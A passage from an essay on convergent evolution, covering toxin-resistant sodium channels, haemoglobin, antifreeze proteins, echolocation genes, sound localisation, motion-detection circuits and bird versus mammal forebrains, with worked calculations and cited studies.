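Even the permitted changes impair function. In *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023) put the mutations from two garter snake species that eat toxic newts into rat channels. A single open channel conducted 29% less sodium with one species' three changes and 54% less with the other's four. Muscles from resistant snakes also twitched with about a third of the force of muscles from non-resistant snakes in one species, and about a fifth in the other. Other differences between the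 snakes could explain part of the muscle results, but the channel experiments isolate the effect of the mutations. The two sets of mutations share only the change from aspartate to asparagine in domain IV, so even these two species converged only partly.

### How far the toxin case goes

A snake has several kinds of sodium channel, and resistant muscles are of little use if its nerves fail first. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Contingency in a Multigene Family Facilitates Adaptive Evolution of Toxin Resistance*, sequenced parts of three channel genes in 78 snake species to find the order in which resistance evolved. A channel in small sensory nerves became resistant first, at least 170 million years ago. A channel in larger nerves became resistant in four separate lineages, starting about 38 million years ago, each time through the same replacement of isoleucine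 with valine. The muscle channel became resistant in five species within the last 12 million years, and only in lineages where both nerve channels were already resistant.

The oldest of these changes arose more than 100 million years before the first toxic newts. McGlothlin and colleagues suggest that it was a side effect of selection on how easily the nerves fire. So the same amino acid change that protects one animal from a toxin can have evolved in another for an unrelated reason, and finding it does not establish which pressure produced it. The change that recurred four times reduces toxin sensitivity only twofold in the muscle channel, where researchers have measured it, and perhaps it recurs because it does little damage.

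Pufferfish needed toxin resistance throughout their sodium channel gene family. *Toxin-resistant sodium channels* (2008) reports that all eight channels changed in each of four species, with similar or identical amino acid replacements recurring across channels and species. The channels still differed in how resistant they were.

Matching amino acids may not weaken the toxin's binding in the same way. Geffeney and colleagues used docking software, which predicts how a small molecule sits in a protein, to compare resistant channels from snakes, newts and an octopus. They found no consistent change in the toxin's contacts. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because their three docking analyses also predicted six, four and seven contacts for the same well-studied rat channel.

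A more serious exception is the eastern hog-nosed snake, which eats toxic newts and tolerates about as much tetrodotoxin as the most resistant garter snakes. Its muscle sodium channel has none of the known resistance changes. Nobody knows how it survives, but it may have a blood protein that binds the toxin before it reaches the muscles, as some marine animals do. Even if a working sodium channel can resist tetrodotoxin in only a few ways, an animal may be able to survive the toxin without a resistant channel.

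### Properties that many positions can change

Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and binding oxygen more strongly can help in thin air. Natarajan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *Predictable convergence in hemoglobin function has unpredictable molecular underpinnings*, tested how far highland birds achieve this in the same way. They compared 28 pairs of highland and lowland birds, including hummingbirds, ducks and songbirds. Each pair was either two related species or two populations of one species, and each was a separate instance of adaptation to altitude.

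They purified the haemoglobin and measured P50, the oxygen pressure at which it is half full, so a lower P50 means stronger binding. In 22 of the 28 pairs, the highland bird's main haemoglobin bound oxygen significantly more strongly. The mechanism was similar too, with almost all of the difference coming from stronger binding by the haemoglobin itself. Affinity could also have risen through reduced sensitivity to the chloride and phosphate compounds in red blood cells that weaken haemoglobin's hold on oxygen, but this contributed little.

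The amino acids were much less predictable. Max Perutz, who worked out haemoglobin's structure, had argued that a few replacements at key positions usually account for such adaptations. Natarajan and colleagues found many replacements that had occurred in more than one highland lineage, but their tests showed that only those at four positions, all in one of the protein's two types of chain, contributed to the repeated increases in affinity. Most of the increases came from changes that were unique to one pair or lay outside Perutz's key positions. Counting shared replacements would therefore have overestimated how similar the adaptations were. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2018) reported the same combination of repeatable function and unpredictable mutations in birds from other mountain ranges.

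Part of the explanation is that many mutations can shift oxygen affinity slightly, and part is that a given mutation does not work in every bird. Several highland hummingbirds and a highland flowerpiercer (a songbird) have the amino acid serine at position 83 of their haemoglobin. Natarajan and colleagues inferred the haemoglobins of extinct ancestors from living birds' sequences, produced them in bacteria and introduced serine at position 83 in each. The change raised oxygen affinity in the ancestors of hummingbirds and of flowerpiercers. It had no detectable effect in two much older ancestors, one of them the common ancestor of all living birds. Changes elsewhere in the protein had apparently made the mutation effective in some lineages, and it may still be ineffective in others.

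The connection between function and sequence is even looser in myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Diving mammals have very high concentrations of it, at which proteins tend to clump together. Allard and Kumar describe how several diving lineages evolved myoglobin with more electric charge on its surface, which keeps the molecules apart. This effect depends on the total charge, and changes at many positions can add to it.

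Suppose a lineage needs three extra charges and can put them at any of 20 positions. There are 1,140 ways to choose three positions out of 20, so two lineages that gained them at random positions would match on all three about once in 1,140 times, but would share at least one position about 40% of the time. A shared change in two diving mammals is therefore not enough to show that the task required it.

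Even in the same animals, the same pressure can affect different proteins differently. Cows and langur monkeys both ferment leaves in the front part of the stomach and then digest the bacteria that did the fermenting. Allard and Kumar cite a 1997 test that found more shared changes than expected by chance in the two animals' lysozymes, enzymes that break open bacteria. They also report that another group of digestive enzymes, the RNases, reached similar functions in ruminants and the langurs' family of monkeys through entirely different amino acid replacements. Knowing that two animals digest food in the same way is therefore not enough to predict which of their proteins will share the same changes.

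### The same antifreeze from different genes

Many fish in polar seas have antifreeze proteins, which stick to small ice crystals and stop them from growing. Allard and Kumar describe several kinds that evolved independently and have different structures, so the function allows more than one solution. Yet Antarctic notothenioids and Arctic cod, which are only distantly related, have nearly identical antifreeze glycoproteins, which are long chains of a short repeated unit with sugars attached.

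The genes have unrelated origins, although the molecules they produce closely match. The notothenioid gene developed partly from the gene for a digestive enzyme, while the cod gene arose from DNA that had not coded for a protein.

So lineages can evolve closely matching molecules without inheriting the same gene. Evolution can apparently start from very different material and still assemble a simple repeated structure that sticks to ice. But other kinds of antifreeze exist, so someone who knew only that a fish lived in freezing water could not have predicted this particular molecule.

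### Echolocation and the chance baseline

Echolocating bats and toothed whales such as dolphins find prey by listening for echoes of high-pitched sounds. To hear them, they need prestin, a motor protein in the hearing cells of the inner ear, to move back and forth at very high frequencies. Researchers found that the two groups share several amino acid changes in prestin, and later found similar patterns in other hearing genes. Few changes seem able to make prestin move faster without breaking it, so it looks like another case where a function allows few solutions.

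The scan that reported convergence at more than 200 loci extended the search to the whole genome. For every position in every protein, the researchers compared how well two family trees explained the amino acids seen in living species. One was the accepted tree, and the other was a deliberately false tree that grouped the echolocating mammals together. They took a better fit to the false tree as a sign of convergence. These loci included some known hearing genes, but according to Allard and Kumar, hearing genes were not significantly overrepresented. This should have been a warning, since a real signal of echolocation ought to be concentrated in genes that affect hearing.

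The re-analysis that grouped bats with cows produced similar levels of apparent convergence. Another team looked at the branches of the tree on which echolocation probably evolved and counted convergent changes, where both lineages switched to the same amino acid, and divergent changes, where they switched to different ones. The team found no excess of convergent changes relative to divergent ones.

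Simple arithmetic shows why a genome contains so many accidental matches. Suppose researchers compare N positions, each lineage has changed at a fraction c of them, and two lineages that both change at a position arrive at the same amino acid with probability s. If the changes are independent, the expected number of matches is

E = N × c² × s

With 5 million positions, changes at 2% of them in each lineage and s = 0.2, this gives 5,000,000 × 0.0004 × 0.2 = 400 identical changes without any shared pressure. The result also depends on how the changes are distributed. If only a tenth of the positions can change, the same number of changes falls on 500,000 positions, at 20% of them in each lineage, and the expected number of matches rises to 500,000 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 4,000. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold difference like this is why the choice of model for how amino acids change can decide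 whether a result appears significant.

A claim of convergence therefore needs a null model to estimate how much would occur by chance. One baseline comes from comparing species that don't share the trait, such as cows and bats, which have no echolocation in common. Another is the number of divergent changes, which shows how often both lineages changed at the same position for any reason. Researchers can also simulate evolution without selection for the trait, although the estimate is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions. An old argument about myoglobin lacked such a baseline. Family trees built from myoglobin sequences wrongly grouped the harbour seal with whales, and some biologists took this as proof of convergence. Allard and Kumar note that a misplaced species is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that sequences have converged.

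Newer methods include the baseline in the analysis. CSUBST compares matching changes that alter the protein with matching changes in the DNA that leave the protein unaltered. Selection on the protein should increase only the changes that alter it. ESL-PSC pairs each echolocating species with a close relative that does not echolocate, such as a dolphin with a cow, which removes much of the similarity due to ancestry. It searches for the smallest set of genes that can distinguish the two groups. Allard and Kumar report that hearing genes were strongly overrepresented among the genes it ranked highest.

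A third method, ACEP, looks for similarities that do not depend on identical amino acids. It uses a protein language model, a neural network trained on millions of protein sequences, to turn each protein into a list of numbers, and tests whether the lists for bats and whales are more similar than simulated evolution would make them. ACEP identified prestin and found an excess of genes for sensory perception, but not of genes specifically for hearing. The sensory excess was absent when bats were paired with cattle and their relatives. Allard and Kumar suggest that echolocation may depend unusually heavily on identical amino acid changes, which ACEP was not designed to detect.

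Researchers still don't know how many genes besides prestin are involved. Some studies reduce noise by discarding positions that vary a lot between species, but this can exclude about 90% of the data. One such study found an excess of genes for fast muscles but no excess of genes for hearing. Few independent studies have compared the methods, partly because nobody knows the full genetic basis of echolocation, which they would need to check the results.

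### Predicting when mechanisms will match

Allard and Kumar hypothesize that the level at which lineages match depends on the kind of trait. They expect identical amino acid changes mostly in traits that depend directly on the finely tuned chemistry of particular proteins, such as resistance to toxins and acute senses. Body shape and the timing of life events depend on many interacting genes, so they expect matches there mainly in gene regulation or in whole pathways. They also expect lost traits to match mostly at coarser levels, because there are many ways to break a gene. They say the hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

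The return of mammals to the sea fits this view. Whales, seals and manatees returned separately, and searches for identical amino acid changes found few genes and no clear pattern. Searches for genes whose rate of evolution had shifted in all three groups found hundreds, many of them related to skin, the senses and muscle. Living in the sea involves many tasks, and much of the adaptation consisted of losing traits useful only on land.

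To predict a mechanism, it is most useful to ask how many changes could produce the required function without harming the part's other functions. There are likely to be few if the pressure acts on a specific target, as tetrodotoxin does on the mouth of one pore. There are also fewer when the function demands extreme performance. Prestin has to work near the limit of what such a motor can do, while a highland bird needs only a moderate shift in oxygen affinity. The number also depends on how many parts can be adjusted. Myoglobin's total charge can change at many positions, but a toxin that touches ten amino acids, several of them indispensable, leaves very little to adjust. When all three conditions hold, it is reasonable to predict a shared mechanism even in distant relatives. If many small changes can add up to the same result, it is safer to predict that the function will match but the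 details will differ.

Such a prediction applies only to lineages that solve the problem in the same part of the system, which the hog-nosed snake apparently does not. Researchers also have to count the possible solutions for the lineage in question, since a change that helps a hummingbird may do nothing in another bird. They should make and test the alternatives before checking which ones the lineages evolved, because they can easily see a match and decide afterwards that the task must have allowed few solutions.

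## The same sensory computation in different neural circuits

Researchers can find out how many variants of a protein work by making and testing them, but nobody can do that with a brain circuit. Some sensory tasks, however, are simple enough to write as an equation, and for two of them theorists proposed specific algorithms long before anyone recorded from the cells involved. These tasks are locating sounds by comparing arrival times at the two ears, which birds and mammals both do, and detecting which way an image is moving, which flies and mammals both do.

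### The time difference between the ears

A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. Suppose the ears are a distance d apart, sound travels at speed c, and a distant source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead. The sound travels an extra distance of d × sin θ to the farther ear, so it arrives there later by

Δt = (d / c) × sin θ

With d = 0.2 m and c = 343 m/s, sound from a source directly to one side reaches the two ears about 580 microseconds apart. For a source 1° from straight ahead, the difference is about 10 microseconds. People can detect this difference, even though a single nerve impulse lasts about 1,000 microseconds. Smith and Price (2014), in *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity*, put human acuity for low-pitched tones at around 1° near the midline.

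The formula leaves out the extra distance sound travels as it bends around the head. Including it raises the human maximum to about 690 microseconds, according to Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014) in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*. The maximum for a gerbil is 120 microseconds.

The head also makes the sound quieter at the farther ear. *The natural history of sound localization in mammals* (Grothe and Pecka, 2014) explains that this level difference becomes large only when the wavelength is shorter than the width of the head, which for humans means at frequencies above roughly 1.3 kHz. An animal with a tiny head can therefore use level differences if it hears high frequencies, but an animal that hears only low frequencies has to rely on timing.

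### Delay lines in the barn owl

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure the time difference. Nerve fibres from each ear run to a row of neurons, and signals take longer to reach some neurons than others. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, which fires most when signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 200 microseconds early, the most active neuron is the one whose connection from the right ear is 200 microseconds slower than its connection from the left. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound, an arrangement called a place code.

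In mathematical terms, the row computes a cross-correlation. It multiplies the left ear's signal L by a delayed copy of the right ear's signal R, averages the product over time, and does this for many delays τ at once:

C(τ) = average of L(t) × R(t − τ)

The delay with the largest C equals the time difference.

The barn owl's brain closely matches the Jeffress model. *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (Encke and Dietz, 2022) notes that anatomists found the predicted delay lines in the owl's nucleus laminaris, the part of the brainstem that first compares the timing of signals from the two ears. The original recordings came from neurons that respond to sounds above 3 kHz, but *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis* (Palanca-Castan and Köppl, 2015) reports that owl neurons still fit the model at several hundred hertz.

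### Two broad channels in mammals

Mammals compare arrival times in a different nucleus, the medial superior olive, whose neurons also detect coincidences. But Encke and Dietz note that nobody has found a comparable array of delay lines there. Most of the nucleus's neurons on each side of the brain respond best to a time difference of around one eighth of the sound's cycle. For a 500 Hz tone, whose cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, that is 250 microseconds. This is about twice the largest difference a gerbil's head can produce, so no single sound source in the gerbil's surroundings would make such a neuron respond at its maximum.

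The neuron can still be informative, because its activity rises or falls steadily as the source moves from one side to the other. In the two-channel model, the brain works out direction by comparing the total activity of the two hemispheres. Suppose each hemisphere's activity follows a cosine that peaks an eighth of a cycle to one side, and φ is the time difference expressed as an angle, with 2π for a full cycle. The difference in activity is then

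cos(φ − π/4) − cos(φ + π/4) = √2 × sin φ

The difference is zero for a sound straight ahead and changes fastest there, where animals also locate sounds best. For a 500 Hz tone that arrives 100 microseconds early at one ear, φ is about 0.31 and the difference is about 0.44.

Behavioural experiments don't show which code people use. Encke and Dietz fitted a two-channel model to eight published studies of how well people detect tones and other signals with two ears. The model explained 98% of the variance when they fitted each study separately, and 93% with one set of parameters for all of them. But models based on cross-correlation had already predicted many results of this kind, and researchers still use them for human data. Two quite different codes can produce nearly the same behaviour, so the evidence against delay lines in mammals comes mainly from anatomy and recordings of neurons.

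### The dispute over inhibition

Researchers know less about how mammals produce the delays than about what their neurons respond to. Grothe and Pecka argue that an older circuit for level differences, the lateral superior olive, explains how the delays arise. Its neurons receive excitation from the ear on their own side and inhibition from the other ear, so their activity reflects which side is louder. The inhibitory signal must cross the brain and pass through an extra synapse, but thick nerve fibres and one of the fastest known synapses let it arrive in time.

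This precision also makes the neurons sensitive to timing. Franken, Bondy and colleagues (2021) found in *Glycinergic axonal inhibition subserves acute spatial sensitivity* that neurons in this supposed level detector respond to very small time differences. Grothe and Pecka regard the medial superior olive as a modified version of the same circuit, with added excitation from the opposite ear and inhibition from the ear on its own side. They propose that inhibition arriving slightly before the excitation holds back the neuron's response and so shifts the time difference it responds to best. When researchers blocked inhibition in living animals, the preferred time differences moved towards zero, as this proposal predicts.

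Palanca-Castan and Köppl are more doubtful. They point out that researchers disagree about whether inhibition is precise enough to do this, and that removing it in slices of gerbil brain had no systematic effect on the neurons' preferred time differences. *Yes, there is a medial nucleus of the trapezoid body in humans* argues that timed inhibition is important, but acknowledges that the evidence from living animals is indirect and controversial. The delays could also come from the insulation of nerve fibres, from small mismatches between the two inner ears, or from the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. The two-channel code could be right whichever of these produces the delays.

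Inhibition also matters in birds, but mostly for a different purpose. Grothe and Pecka report that it keeps neurons in the nucleus laminaris sensitive to timing whether a sound is loud or soft. This inhibition uses the transmitter GABA instead of glycine and usually does not follow the timing of the sound, although some does at very low frequencies.

### Ancestry, head size and the chicken

Grothe and Pecka attribute the difference between birds and mammals to their evolutionary history. Both groups inherited the sensory hair cells of the inner ear from a common ancestor, but they evolved eardrums separately more than 200 million years ago. The early relatives of birds were mostly large, and their single middle-ear bone transmitted low frequencies best. The sounds they heard differed greatly in timing between the ears but hardly at all in level. Early mammals were smaller than laboratory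 mice, and their three tiny middle-ear bones favoured high frequencies. Their heads produced time differences of less than 50 microseconds but substantial level differences. On this account, mammals evolved a level detector first, and some adapted it for timing after they became larger and began to use low-pitched calls.

The anatomy fits this history, since birds have no counterpart of the lateral superior olive and detect level differences elsewhere in the brainstem, with the roles of the two ears reversed. But biologists reconstructed the history from fossils and living animals, and they cannot restart the lineages from an earlier point the way Lenski's laboratory restarted its frozen bacteria.

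Harper and colleagues propose that the code depends on head size and sound frequency. They calculated which set of preferred time differences would let a population of neurons measure the real ones most precisely. For large heads and high frequencies, the best arrangement resembles Jeffress's, with preferences spread over the whole range. For small heads and low frequencies, it is better to have two groups of neurons with preferences outside the range that the head can produce. The model puts the boundary of this low-frequency region at about 0.12 divided by the animal's largest time difference, which gives 1,000 Hz for a gerbil and about 209 Hz for a macaque. Harper and colleagues then checked recordings from five mammals:

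| Animal | Largest time difference (microseconds) | Low-frequency preferences outside the natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 86% |
| Gerbil | 120 | 82% |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 73% |
| Cat | 250–325 | 73% |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 65% |

In macaques, the only species with enough data at high frequencies, the preferences above about 1,000 Hz were statistically indistinguishable from an even spread. So the same animal can have something like a two-channel code for low-frequency sounds and something like a Jeffress code for high-frequency ones. The model fit the data only approximately. Real preferences were much more scattered than it predicted, and some of the predicted clusters did not appear. Still, it predicted how the code would change with frequency without using any information about mammalian ancestry.

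Chickens are a useful test because they have the same nucleus as the barn owl, the nucleus laminaris, but a small head. The distance between their ears limits differences in a sound's arrival time to about 75 microseconds, although an air passage between the middle ears raises this to nearly 200 at 800 Hz. Palanca-Castan and Köppl combined 124 new recordings from the nucleus, mostly at low frequencies, with earlier data. Above roughly 500 Hz, many neurons responded most strongly to time differences outside the natural range, but the steep parts of their response curves were spread evenly across it. That suggests a modified Jeffress code, in which the slopes instead of the peaks map direction.

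Below about 500 Hz, neither model fitted. The steep parts of the curves lay outside the likely natural range of time differences, and none were near the midline. Within each hemisphere, some curves rose towards the left and others towards the right, so the hemisphere's total activity would not have indicated direction. For a largest time difference of 200 microseconds, Harper and colleagues' formula predicts that chickens should have a two-channel code below 600 Hz. The true boundary may be lower, because the natural range may be wider at very low frequencies.

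Ancestry does not explain the result either, since the barn owl inherited the same nucleus and still has a Jeffress-like code at low frequencies. Palanca-Castan and Köppl suggest that owls need more precision because of how they hunt. If so, the function differs between the two birds, and we have less reason to expect the same mechanism.

The physics of the task alone is enough to predict that a brain would bring the two ears' signals together and respond to their relative timing at a resolution of microseconds. Both birds and mammals do this with coincidence detectors, though Grothe and Pecka allow that some of the underlying circuitry may be inherited. Adding the animal's head size and hearing range makes it possible to predict much of the code in mammals, but not in chickens. The source of the delays and the role of inhibition depend on what each lineage already had, and are hard to predict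 from the task.

### Two ways to detect motion

A light-sensitive cell can register that its patch of the image has become brighter, but it cannot register which side the light came from. A circuit has to compare at least two points, A on the left and B on the right, at different times. The detector named after Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt delays the signal from one point, multiplies it by the current signal from the other, and subtracts the mirror image of this product:

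R(t) = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

Suppose each point gives a brief signal of 1 when a bright edge passes and 0 otherwise. The delay τ is 50 milliseconds, and an edge moving right takes 50 milliseconds to get from A to B.

| Time | What happens | A(t − τ) × B(t) | A(t) × B(t − τ) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The edge passes A | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 50 ms | The edge passes B as A's delayed signal arrives | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 | +1 |
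| 100 ms | B's delayed signal arrives | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |

An edge moving left at the same speed gives −1, because B's delayed signal coincides with A's current one. If the whole scene brightens at once, the output stays at 0. This simple version would miss an edge that took 200 milliseconds to travel between A and B. More realistic versions replace the fixed delay with a filter that spreads the signal over time, so they respond to a range of speeds.

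Horace Barlow and William Levick, who studied the rabbit's retina, proposed that the delayed signal blocks a response instead of amplifying one. A simple version is

R(t) = max(0, A(t) − B(t − τ))

When the edge moves right, A's signal gets through before B's delayed signal arrives, and the output is 1. When the edge moves left, B's delayed signal arrives at the same time as A's and cancels it, so the output is 0.

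Both detectors can respond most strongly to rightward motion, but an experimenter can distinguish them by flashing two lights in sequence. If the cell multiplies its inputs, a left flash followed by a right flash produces a larger response than the sum of the responses to each flash alone. If one input blocks the other, flashes in the opposite order produce a smaller response than the sum.

### T4 and T5 cells in the fly

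The first cells in the fly's visual system to respond to the direction of motion are T4 cells, which detect moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which detect moving dark ones. In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) used a telescope to shine light on single points of the fly's visual grid while recording from individual T4 cells. When points were flashed one after another in the cell's preferred direction, the response was larger than the sum of the responses to each flash alone, and when the order was reversed, it was smaller. The T4 cell therefore combines both schemes, with amplification on one side of the area it responds to, suppression on the other, and some overlap in the middle.

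The result depended on the stimulus. With very wide bars, single flashes produced almost no response, so suppression had almost nothing to reduce and only amplification was visible. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about which mechanism flies use.

Haag and colleagues also simulated detectors with both mechanisms and with either one alone. The combined detector barely responded to motion in the wrong direction, while the single-mechanism versions responded strongly. But larger cells further along in the fly's visual system in effect subtract the signals of detectors for opposite directions, and after this subtraction the three versions behaved much alike. Researchers recording only from those larger cells could easily have missed the difference.

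For T5 cells, *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* reports the same combination of amplification and suppression. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* instead describes a linear mechanism, in which brightening and darkening have opposite effects, and compares it to that of cells in the visual cortex of carnivores and primates. If the linear account is right, T5 cells share an algorithm with mammalian cortical cells that have a very different anatomy.

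It is not obvious how a nerve cell could multiply. Borst (2018), in *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*, proposes that one input excites the T4 cell while another stops inhibiting it. Let x be the strength of the excitation, and let y be the strength of the signal that switches off the inhibition, both between 0 and 1. With Borst's values, the cell's voltage in millivolts, relative to a cell with no input at all, is

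V = (50x − 10(1 − y)) / (x + (1 − y) + 1)

With both signals at 0, V is −5. Excitation alone (x = 1) raises it by 18.3, and switching off the inhibition alone (y = 1) raises it by 5. Both together raise it by 30, more than the 23.3 obtained by adding the separate effects. Inhibition holds open channels through which current leaks, so the same excitation has a larger effect once they close.

This is a model, but it fits the known inputs of the T4 cell. Input from a cell called Mi9 appears to be inhibitory and weakens when its patch of the image brightens. Inputs from Mi1 and Tm3 excite the centre of the T4 cell. An inhibitory input from Mi4 on the far side could provide the suppression.

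### Starburst cells in mammals

In the mammalian retina, starburst amacrine cells do much of the computation of motion direction. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024) describes them as flat cells with no axon, whose branches radiate from the centre and release both GABA and acetylcholine. Each branch responds best to motion along its own direction. The ganglion cells, which carry signals to the brain, connect selectively to branches pointing in a particular direction, and inhibition from these branches suppresses their response to motion in the direction opposite to the one they prefer. A single starburst cell has branches for many directions, unlike a T4 cell, which prefers only one.

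Even the mouse retina can compute direction in more than one way. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses* (2019), Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues altered mice so that the starburst branches no longer distinguished directions. The ganglion cells remained almost as selective as before. Differences in timing between the excitation and inhibition they received from starburst cells were enough to keep them selective.

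Flies and mammals resemble each other more in how they organise these signals. Both have separate pathways for brightening and darkening, with T4 and T5 cells in the fly and two types of starburst cell in the mammal. Both also seem to have maps of self-motion. When an animal moves forward, the image streams outwards from the point the animal is heading towards, so the direction of motion differs across the eye. In the mouse retina, the preferred directions of ganglion cells change gradually across the visual field, in four patterns that match moving forward, backward, up and down.

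*Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* (Henning, Ramos-Traslosheros et al., 2022) reports a similar result in flies. The researchers recorded responses at 3,537 sites in T4 and T5 cells from 14 animals. The cells' preferred directions formed six patterns, each matching the visual motion produced by a combination of turning and moving in a straight line. Henning and colleagues call the similarity to mice convergent evolution, and suggest that flies have more patterns because flight allows more kinds of movement.

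The layout of the fly's eye could also explain the number six. Its lenses form a hexagonal grid, and the average directions of the six groups match the grid's diagonals. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* traces the preferred directions of T4 cells to this layout. The gradual change across the visual field may be an adaptation to self-motion, and the number of patterns may come from the eye that flies already had.

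### Starburst cells without strong direction selectivity

In *Defining morphologically and genetically distinct GABAergic/cholinergic amacrine cell subtypes*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for starburst cells in zebrafish. They found a type that has similar branches and transmitters to mammalian starburst cells and also depends on the gene *sox2*. They also found a second, larger type with straight, unbranched arms. Disabling another gene, *fezf1*, moved some of the starburst-like cells to the wrong layer of the retina, as it does in mice. These similarities make it likely that fish and mammals inherited the cells from a common ancestor, which Yoshimatsu and Baden date to at least 400 million years ago.

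But few of the fish cells' branches responded strongly to direction. Li and colleagues found that 28.8% of 1,163 small sites on the starburst-like cells met their threshold for direction selectivity, as did 7.8% of 1,208 sites on the second type. Removing either type made the fish less likely to follow moving stripes with their eyes, but did not eliminate the reflex. The method for removing the starburst-like cells may also have affected some cells in the brain.

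Yoshimatsu and Baden caution that technical limits could explain the weak responses. The fish were also larvae, and in their tiny eyes a starburst cell covers about 15° of the scene, more than three times as much as in most mammals. If the result holds, the radiating shape probably evolved for some purpose other than detecting motion, and fish detect direction mainly by other means.

### What the task of detecting motion requires

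Two features of a motion detector can be predicted from the task alone, and flies and mammals have both. First, the detector has to delay or filter the signals from A and B differently. Reversing the direction of an edge swaps the order in which the two points respond, so a circuit that treats them identically cannot tell the directions apart. Second, the detector needs a nonlinear step, such as multiplication, suppression or a threshold. A circuit that only delays signals and adds them has the same average output for both directions, because the order of the signals doesn't affect the average of their sum.

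The choice of nonlinear step is much harder to predict, since several work and the T4 cell uses two. Someone who knows how the animal moves could partly predict the maps of self-motion. Neither argument requires separate pathways for brightening and darkening, and their presence in two lineages is only weak evidence that the task favours them. The task gives no reason to expect starburst cells or T4 cells. Knowing an animal's ancestry would help predict which cells it uses, but it could also mislead. A biologist who knew the mouse retina and then found starburst cells in a fish would have wrongly expected them to be strongly direction selective.

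## Bird and mammal forebrains, and the problem of shared inheritance

Birds and mammals both locate sounds with coincidence detectors, but they may have inherited part of that circuitry from a common ancestor. Any inherited part evolved only once, so counting it twice overstates the evidence that locating sounds favours it.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a task either allows few solutions, so that two independent lineages match 80% of the time, or allows many, so that they match 10% of the time. Lineages that inherited the mechanism and kept it match in both cases. If q is the probability that they inherited it, a match favours "few solutions" over "many" by a factor of

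[q + 0.8 × (1 − q)] / [q + 0.1 × (1 − q)]

When inheritance is impossible, the factor is 8. A 10% chance of inheritance lowers it to about 4.3, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 1.6, which is very weak evidence. For language models, human text could play a role similar to genetic inheritance.

An inherited mechanism that has survived in both lineages for hundreds of millions of years evidently works, but we can't tell from its survival whether another mechanism would have worked as well.

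### The three-station circuit

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. No trace of its brain survives, so biologists have to reconstruct it from living animals. They have argued for decades about the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates. In mammals, the pallium consists largely of the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have no neocortex. Most of their pallium is a mass of neuron clusters called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), and a smaller structure, the hyperpallium, lies above it.

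Early anatomists took this as a sign that birds act mostly on reflex, but ravens plan ahead and crows use tools. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares what a bird does with a 10-gram brain to what a chimpanzee does with a 400-gram one.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar circuit in the neocortex and in both bird structures. The thalamus, a sensory relay deeper in the brain, sends signals to a first group of neurons. These pass the signals to a second group, which combines them with other information. A third group sends the result out of the pallium.

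| Station | Mammal neocortex | Bird DVR (visual circuit) | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the thalamus | layer 4 | entopallium | intercalated part |
| Integration | layers 2 and 3 | dorsal nidopallium, mesopallium | intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Output | layers 5 and 6 | arcopallium | apical part |

This match is partly due to the coarse description, since almost any circuit that takes in signals, combines them and acts on the result will have something like these three stations. The wiring differs in finer detail. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021) notes that the integrating neurons of birds send more feedback to the other two stations, and that input neurons in the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, which helps to select movements. However, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the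 E and the MVL*) found that the connections between the entopallium and part of the mesopallium in pigeons run both ways but mostly from input to integration.

The three-station description leaves out other similarities. According to *Conscious birds* (2025), imaging of nerve fibres showed that the bird pallium has layers and columns with repeated circuits, as the neocortex does, although only in sensory areas.

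### Karten and Puelles

In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped connections in pigeon brains and found that the DVR was wired much like the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and reached the opposite conclusion, because the neocortex grows from the dorsal sector of the embryonic pallium and the DVR grows mainly from the ventral sector. In mammals, the ventral sector produces much of the amygdala and the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells.

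The hyperpallium grows from the dorsal sector, as the neocortex does, so Puelles's argument does not apply to it. A bird could therefore have one circuit with the same embryonic origin as the neocortex and another with a different origin.

Gene activity did not settle the matter. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* (2019) compared six genes that are typical of the neocortex's deep layers, where the output neurons are. If cells with the same connections had the same ancestry, these genes should be active in the bird's output station. Two of the six genes fitted this expectation.

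Part of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence of homology. García-Moreno and Molnár (2020), in *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution*, treat the developmental history of cells as fundamental to establishing it. Someone who gives more weight to adult connections can accept every observation about embryos and still side with Karten.

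### When and where the neurons form

*Science* published three studies of the question in February 2025. In one, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tested whether the circuits develop the same way. They injected embryos with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their new DNA. Neurons born shortly after the injection keep the label, so researchers can later see where they settled.

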